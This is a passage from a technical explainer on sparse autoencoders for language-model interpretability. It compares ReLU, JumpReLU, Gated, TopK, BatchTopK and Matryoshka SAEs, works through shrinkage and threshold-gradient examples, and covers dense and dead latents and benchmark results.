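In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) found even denser latents in MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. Their SAE has 16,384 latents, and an average of 256 are active on each sample (one token position), so the average latent is active on 1.6% of samples. One latent was active on 99.3% of samples and another on 86.8%.

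The first latent can't be half of a balanced pair. It is active on 99.3% of samples, so an opposite latent that was never active at the same time could be active on at most 0.7%. The first latent more likely reflects a constant offset or a quantity that is nearly always positive.

A language model wrote a description of each latent, and Bouzid and colleagues scored each description by how well it predicted whether the latent was active. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Descriptions scored 0.40 for the latent active on 99.3% of samples and 0.67 for the one active on 86.8%, which was described as a detailed comparison with earlier images. The description of a latent for a raised hemidiaphragm (one side of the diaphragm), active on only 0.03% of samples, scored 0.97.

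This kind of test works poorly for very dense latents. Whether the first latent is on or off conveys only about 0.06 bits per sample, so any useful information is probably in how strongly it is active, which the score doesn't measure. Across all the latents in MAIRA-2's SAE, activation frequency did not correlate with the score. Nearly half of them scored below 0.5, so many less dense latents were also hard to explain.

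### Penalizing high frequencies

If dense latents are artefacts, it makes sense to train SAEs that avoid them. An ordinary L0 penalty can't do this, because it depends only on the average activation frequency. Smith and colleagues therefore added a term for the square of each latent's frequency, which gives a penalty of the form

λ · Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ² / p₀)

where pᵢ is the activation frequency of latent i and p₀ sets the frequency at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With p₀ = 0.1, a latent that is active on 50% of tokens contributes 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 to the sum, while fifty latents that are active on 1% each, with the same total L0, contribute only 0.55. Using the squared term alone would also discourage very rare latents, because for a given average frequency it is smallest when all latents are active equally often.

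Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It removed nearly all the dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. The SAEs trained with the penalty had slightly worse reconstruction than standard JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, but still compared favourably with TopK SAEs. Interpretability scores weighted by frequency tended to be better than for standard JumpReLU SAEs, while unweighted scores showed no clear pattern.

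The penalty also rewards an SAE for splitting up dense latents, so its small downside doesn't show that they are unnecessary. With p₀ = 0.1, a latent that is active on 40% of tokens contributes 2 to the sum. Five latents that divide those tokens equally between them have the same total L0 but contribute only 0.72. If they all have the same direction as the original, the reconstruction doesn't change, and five uninterpretable latents have replaced one. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test the new SAEs on practical tasks such as steering.

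A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the note that describes the penalty, objected that dense latents might be the basis directions of a real dense subspace. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could take an SAE further from the model's features even as its interpretability scores improved. The researchers agreed that this was plausible and said they offered the penalty as an idea to build on, without claiming it was better than standard training. Removing the original dense subspace from the activations and retraining with the penalty would help test the objection. If the rarer latents only divide up that subspace, many of them should disappear.

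## ReLU or JumpReLU in the encoder

In a ReLU encoder, a latent's bias helps determine whether the latent is on and also affects how strongly it is on, which is why a negative bias causes shrinkage. JumpReLU separates these two effects by giving each latent its own threshold.

Suppose a latent represents a concept that is present in two of five tokens. Its pre-activations are 3.0 and 2.0 on those tokens and 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 on the others, where overlap with other dictionary directions produces small values. If 3.0 and 2.0 are the correct strengths, the encoders compare as follows:

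| | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | – |
| ReLU | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain ReLU leaves two false positives. The bias removes them but also shrinks the correct values, which doubles the squared error. Larger weights can't fully correct this shrinkage. For example, multiplying the two shrunken values by 1.25 gives about 3.1 and 1.9.

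### How an L1 penalty causes shrinkage

An L1 penalty favours the same shift. For one active latent with a dictionary direction of length 1 and a correct strength c, the loss is

(c − f)² + λf

which is lowest at f = c − λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 3.0 becomes 2.5 and a strength of 2.0 becomes 1.5, as in the third row of the table. Anything below 0.5 becomes zero. Weak activations suffer most in relative terms, since 3.0 loses 17% of its value and 0.6 loses 83%.

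An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount λ to the loss whenever the output is nonzero, whatever its size. The best output is then c if c² is greater than λ, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.25, this is a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5. *AbsTopK* (2025) generalizes this connection by deriving the ReLU from an L1 penalty, and JumpReLU and TopK from L0 penalties. The plain ReLU is the limit as the L1 penalty approaches zero.

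Rescaling can also lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. For example, halving every activation and doubling the length of every dictionary direction halves the penalty. Researchers prevent this by fixing the directions at length 1 or by multiplying each activation by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty.

### Zero-bias autoencoders

Researchers noticed the bias problem well before they used sparse autoencoders to study language models. In *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) observed that the hidden biases of regularized autoencoders tend to become strongly negative. This happened in a ReLU autoencoder trained on corrupted images and in a contractive autoencoder, which had sigmoid units and a penalty on sensitivity to small input changes. They attributed it to the hidden units' two roles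 of selecting which weight vectors take part in a reconstruction and supplying the coefficients.

A negative bias harms the coefficients even in a single unit. Suppose the unit uses the same weight s to encode and decode, so that it reconstructs an input of strength c as s(sc + b). With s = 1 and b = 0, it reconstructs every positive c exactly. With b = −0.5, the weight has to exceed 1 to compensate, and then the reconstruction is exact at only one strength, which is about 2.6 when s = 1.1. The output is too small for weaker inputs and too large for stronger ones. For this reason, Konda and colleagues compare such autoencoders to clustering, in which each unit covers a small region around a typical example. Clustering works poorly for data that vary in many independent ways, because it needs too many regions.

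They proposed a unit that outputs w · x when this exceeds a threshold θ, and zero otherwise. This "truncated rectifier" is the same function as JumpReLU, but its threshold was a constant, usually 1.0 for every unit, so it needed no gradient. They trained the autoencoder on reconstruction error alone. For classification, they then removed the threshold and used a ReLU without a bias, whereas interpretability researchers keep the threshold because they want the zeros it produces.

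On CIFAR-10 photographs, treated as plain lists of numbers without any layout, a network that started from the truncated-rectifier features reached an accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 63.9% for contractive features. That is a difference of 20 test images out of 10,000. The results on video were clearer:

- On clips of rotating random dots, an autoencoder with thresholded units learned recognizable rotation patterns, while the contractive autoencoder's features looked like noise.
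- On Hollywood2, a set of film clips showing 12 kinds of human action, the truncated rectifier had an average precision of 50.4%. The contractive autoencoder reached 45.2% and K-means clustering 41.0%, with 600 features in each case.

This pattern fits the clustering argument, because video varies in more ways than still images. Erichson and colleagues later introduced the name JumpReLU in a 2019 paper on protecting trained classifiers against inputs designed to fool them.

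### Gated sparse autoencoders

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) separated the same two jobs in SAEs for language models. A Gated SAE computes two pre-activations for each latent. The gate determines whether the latent is on, and the other sets its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't shrink the strengths directly.

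The gate's on/off step has a slope of zero, so gradients from the reconstruction error can't pass through it to train the gate. An extra loss provides that training signal by measuring the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the input from the gate's positive pre-activations.

In a Gated SAE, the pre-activations for the gate and the strength share one set of weights and differ only in scale and bias, so the Gated SAE is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. For example, if the strength is w · x and the gate opens when w · x − 0.5 is positive, the latent outputs w · x when w · x is above 0.5 and zero otherwise.

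The researchers compared Gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs that had 50% more latents, to allow for the extra computation that gating needs in training. They tested both types on a one-layer language model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Gated SAEs reconstructed the activations better at every level of sparsity, and in many places they needed only about half as many active latents for the same quality. Their reconstructions were about the right size, while those of the ReLU SAEs were too small and shrank further as the L1 penalty rose. Human raters found the latents of both types about equally interpretable. The average difference was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2, which could be due to chance.

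Shrinkage explains only a small part of the improvement. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues took a trained ReLU SAE, froze its encoder and dictionary directions, and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a little of the gap to Gated SAEs. The rest of the gap must come from Gated SAEs having better directions, so an L1 penalty apparently also leads an SAE to learn a worse dictionary.

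### Why the threshold has no ordinary gradient

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped the second pre-activation and the L1 penalty. Their loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of latents with z > θ)

where each latent has its own threshold θ. The difficulty is to train θ. If a latent has a pre-activation of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, moving the threshold to 0.49 or 0.51 changes neither the output nor the count, so the derivative is zero. If the threshold passes 0.4, the loss jumps, and a jump has no slope that gradient descent could use.

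The average loss over all tokens behaves differently. Raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off on a small share of tokens, and this share changes smoothly. The derivative of the average loss is

∂E[L]/∂θ = (B − λ) · p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, which reflects how many tokens a small move would affect. B is the average of

2θ d · (x − x̂)

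over tokens whose pre-activation is exactly θ, where d is the latent's dictionary direction. The calculation treats the latent as half on for these borderline tokens. B is then the amount by which switching the latent on reduces the squared error.

The threshold stops moving when B = λ, that is, when the average benefit on borderline tokens equals the penalty for one active latent. Gradient descent raises the threshold if B is smaller than λ, because the derivative is then negative, and lowers it if B is larger.

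Suppose d has length 1 and the encoder measures strengths correctly when the concept is present. Switching the latent on at strength θ then reduces the squared error by θ² if the concept is present and increases it by θ² if it is absent. If a share q of the borderline tokens contain the concept,

B = (2q − 1)θ²

The following values use λ = 0.25:

| Threshold | Borderline tokens with the concept | B | Effect on the threshold |
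|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | Rises |
| 0.6 | 85% | 0.25 | Stays |
| 1.0 | 90% | 0.80 | Falls |

The threshold therefore settles where activations are both reliable and strong enough to justify the sparsity penalty. If every borderline token contained the concept, the threshold would settle at √λ, or 0.5, which matches the earlier calculation for a single latent.

### The kernel window

Hardly any token in a batch has a pre-activation exactly equal to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use all tokens within a narrow window of width ε around it. For a batch of N tokens, the estimated derivative is

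(1/(Nε)) · Σ (2θ d · (x − x̂) − λ)

where the sum includes only tokens with a pre-activation within ε/2 of θ. Statisticians use the same method, kernel density estimation, to estimate a smooth distribution from a finite sample.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, λ = 0.25 and ε = 0.3 for the five tokens from the start of the section. The window runs from 0.35 to 0.65, so only the token at 0.4 counts. The latent is off on that token, and if the reconstruction is missing nothing in the latent's direction, the first term is zero. The estimate is −0.25/(5 × 0.3), or about −0.17, so the threshold rises further above this false positive.

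A narrow window gives noisy estimates because it contains few tokens, while a wide one includes tokens that provide little information about the threshold. The researchers chose ε = 0.001, after scaling the activations to an average squared length of 1. Several other window shapes worked about as well as this rectangular one.

The SAE still uses the exact jump to compute its output and uses the approximate slope only for the gradient, a method called a straight-through estimator. In this version, the estimator applies only to the thresholds, and all other parameters learn from the reconstruction error alone. The sparsity penalty therefore can't push a latent's strength down, which removes the cause of shrinkage.

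### Tests on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on activations from three places in each of three layers of the language model Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. To measure fidelity, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs did consistently better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs, often slightly better. The researchers call the method a "mild improvement".

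Five people rated the interpretability of 405 latents from 81 SAEs, and their ratings did not differ clearly between the three types of SAE. In a larger test, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then predicted the latent's activations from that explanation. The average scores differed slightly between types, but the scores of individual latents varied much more within each type.

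The JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents, even though they were trained without resampling or an auxiliary loss. In this comparison, a latent was dead if it fired on fewer than one token in 10 million. TopK SAEs trained with AuxK also had few dead latents, but the original version of the Gated SAE had about 40% at layer 20 despite resampling.

JumpReLU SAEs had more dense latents, meaning latents active on more than 10% of tokens, than Gated SAEs, and about as many as TopK SAEs or fewer. Dense latents made up less than 0.06% of all latents even at the highest L0, or fewer than 80 out of 131,000. Still, 78 dense latents would account for at least 7.8 active latents per token on average. With a cut-off of 1%, Gated SAEs had at least as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs.

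The researchers suspected that dense latents might partly explain JumpReLU's better fidelity. Smith and colleagues later used a penalty on dense latents that removed nearly all of them and made reconstruction slightly worse, which gives this suspicion some support.

### How a JumpReLU latent dies

A JumpReLU latent can die more easily than a ReLU latent, because its pre-activation has to exceed the threshold rather than just zero. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the highest pre-activation on any token is 0.49. The latent's output is then always zero, so its encoder weights get no gradient. The threshold gets none either, because with a window of 0.001, only pre-activations between 0.4995 and 0.5005 contribute to its gradient. A ReLU latent with the same weights would be active on some tokens, and its weights would still get a gradient.

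The sparsity penalty can bring a latent to this state. If switching the latent on for borderline tokens never reduces the error by as much as λ, B is below λ everywhere and there is no balance point. The threshold then keeps rising until hardly any token reaches it.

Several choices in the 2024 training method probably helped prevent this. The thresholds started at 0.001, so the encoder was almost an ordinary ReLU at first. The penalty increased gradually over the first 10,000 steps. The researchers also ran the optimizer without momentum because this gave slightly better reconstructions. Without momentum, a latent's parameters also stop changing as soon as its gradient becomes zero, instead of drifting further into the dead region.

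 Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, added a direct remedy, which they call the pre-act loss. It is a small penalty on latents that don't fire:

λ_P · max(0, θ − z) · ‖d‖

On every token where the latent is off, this penalty lowers the threshold and raises the pre-activation, however far apart they are. (The published formula has the latent's output in place of z, which would mainly lower the threshold, but the name of the loss suggests that the pre-activation was meant.) Unlike AuxK, the penalty doesn't depend on whether the latent would improve the reconstruction. It has to be very weak because almost every latent is off on almost every token. Conerly and colleagues set λ_P to 0.000003, compared with about 10 for the main sparsity penalty. They describe the penalty as extremely helpful against dead latents but don't report how many remained.

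They also changed the rest of the training method. The approximate gradient now reaches all the parameters instead of only the thresholds, and the L0 penalty gives way to

λ_S · Σ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

For a direction of length 1, a latent with an activation of 0.1 adds 0.38 to the sum, one with an activation of 0.5 adds 0.96, and one with an activation of 3 adds almost exactly 1. The penalty is therefore close to L0 for strong activations and barely shrinks them, but it still has a slope for weak ones.

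### The width of the window

Anthropic's version also uses a far wider window, with ε = 2. With a starting threshold of about 1.1, the window covers pre-activations from about 0.1 to 2.1, so even pre-activations far below the threshold can contribute to its gradient.

Difficulty of training may be the main practical difference between ReLU and JumpReLU. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a blog post linked to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on L0, describes the original JumpReLU training method as very hard to use. Training took about 2 billion tokens, and changing the sparsity coefficient seemed to have no effect for the first billion or so. The method never worked on small artificial problems. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to the coefficient without such long training, and the method also worked on artificial data.

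The post doesn't test which of Anthropic's changes made the difference. *SynthSAEBench* kept the original training procedure but raised both the window width and the starting threshold to 1.0, and its JumpReLU SAEs trained well, with few dead latents. Relative to the typical length of a 768-dimensional activation vector, the window is about 4% wide in *SynthSAEBench* and 7% in Anthropic's version, compared with 0.1% in the original. This comparison is rough because the scale of the encoder weights also matters, but it suggests that the original window was too narrow for short training runs.

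### BatchTopK and a single threshold

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes a way to train an SAE that has a threshold without computing a gradient for the threshold. During training, the SAE keeps the n × k largest activations in a batch of n tokens, instead of the k largest for each token. The number of active latents therefore varies between tokens, and in one SAE it ranged from one to more than 80.

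After training, the researchers average the smallest activation kept in each batch and use the result as a fixed threshold. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. The user sets the average L0 directly, whereas the original JumpReLU method requires several training runs to find a coefficient that gives the desired L0.

Sharing a single threshold across latents can be a disadvantage when their activations differ in scale. Suppose one latent has correct activations around 5 and false ones up to 1, while another has correct activations around 0.8 and false ones up to 0.1. A shared threshold of 0.5 leaves false positives in the first latent, and a threshold of 1 switches the second one off. Separate thresholds of 1 and 0.5 remove the false activations from both and keep the correct ones.

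In Bussmann and colleagues' tests, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at an L0 of 16, the lowest tested. All the SAEs were trained on 1 billion tokens, and JumpReLU used the narrow 0.001 window. If the blog post's experience is typical, JumpReLU may have needed more training to reach its best results.

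### Comparisons on several tasks

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful latents, so *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of SAE on eight measures, using more than 200 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. For L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, a ReLU variant with a changing penalty (p-annealing), and the ordinary ReLU. For L0 between 100 and 500, most of the differences became small, but the two ReLU types still reconstructed worse than the others.

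The ordinary ReLU SAE also did worse than all the others on four measures of how cleanly latents separate concepts. One of these was absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might fire on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no obvious reason.

But the ranking by reconstruction did not predict the other results. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth on reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures. They use the same activation function as BatchTopK SAEs, with a different training objective. On these tasks, the objective seems to matter more than the choice between JumpReLU and BatchTopK.

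Real language models have no list of correct features, and *SAEBench* scores vary noticeably between training runs. *SynthSAEBench* avoids both problems by using artificial data with known features and five runs per setting. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were again almost equal, and Matryoshka SAEs again had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Their best average F1 score for detecting the true features was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised classifiers.

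### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind kept JumpReLU for its largest public collection of SAEs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained these SAEs on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They say they chose JumpReLU mainly because it did slightly better in earlier comparisons and because it lets them change the sparsity penalty.

They changed the sparsity penalty in two ways. The main penalty now grows with the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, rather than by a fixed amount per active latent. When too few latents are active, it lowers thresholds instead of raising them. They also added a second penalty for latents that fire too often. TopK has no sparsity penalty to modify in this way.

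The SAEs also combine a JumpReLU encoder with Matryoshka training, the objective that did best in *SAEBench*. The window is still 0.001 wide, but the sparsity penalty now takes 50,000 steps to reach full strength, five times as long as in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. The team's choice of JumpReLU is therefore better evidence that the method works reliably at scale than that it is the best available.

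### The case for keeping ReLU

ReLU SAEs are still used as a baseline. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained them alongside BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. ReLU SAEs are simple to train, with no threshold or window width to choose. A small change in the input changes a ReLU latent's output only slightly, but it can make a JumpReLU latent's output jump from zero to its threshold.

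In *SAEBench*, ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 were the best at identifying a labelled concept from a single latent, although the scores were close and most researchers use a lower L0. ReLU SAEs were also about as good as the others at removing specific knowledge from a model.

On small artificial problems, SAEs with an L1 penalty tend to settle at the correct L0 over a wide range of coefficients. According to the blog post on Anthropic's method, JumpReLU SAEs do this too, but much less consistently. The L1 penalty's consistency could be an advantage for language models, where nobody knows the correct L0 and a wrong value can mix features.

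*SynthSAEBench* also found that when the strength of each feature varied widely between examples, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty learned directions closer to the true features than any other type did. Every type, however, became worse at detecting when a feature was present. The researchers don't know why the ReLU SAEs learned better directions, but one possibility is that a ReLU latent keeps learning from weak activations that a threshold would remove. On the standard version of the data, ReLU SAEs did poorly.

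Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues suggest that users could close part of the gap by removing weak activations from a trained ReLU SAE, which amounts to adding a threshold. But their test with rescaled activations shows that such repairs are limited, because they leave the dictionary unchanged.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) started from ReLU SAEs and replaced the ReLU with a learned activation function, keeping L0 nearly the same. In one set of SAEs with an L0 of about 45, the squared error fell from 3.68 to 2.75, and the share of live latents rose from 74.8% to 98.3%. In another set, with an L0 of about 60, the error fell from 2.68 to 1.87 even though the share of live latents fell slightly, from 66.9% to 65.0%, so the better reconstruction there can't have come from having more live latents.
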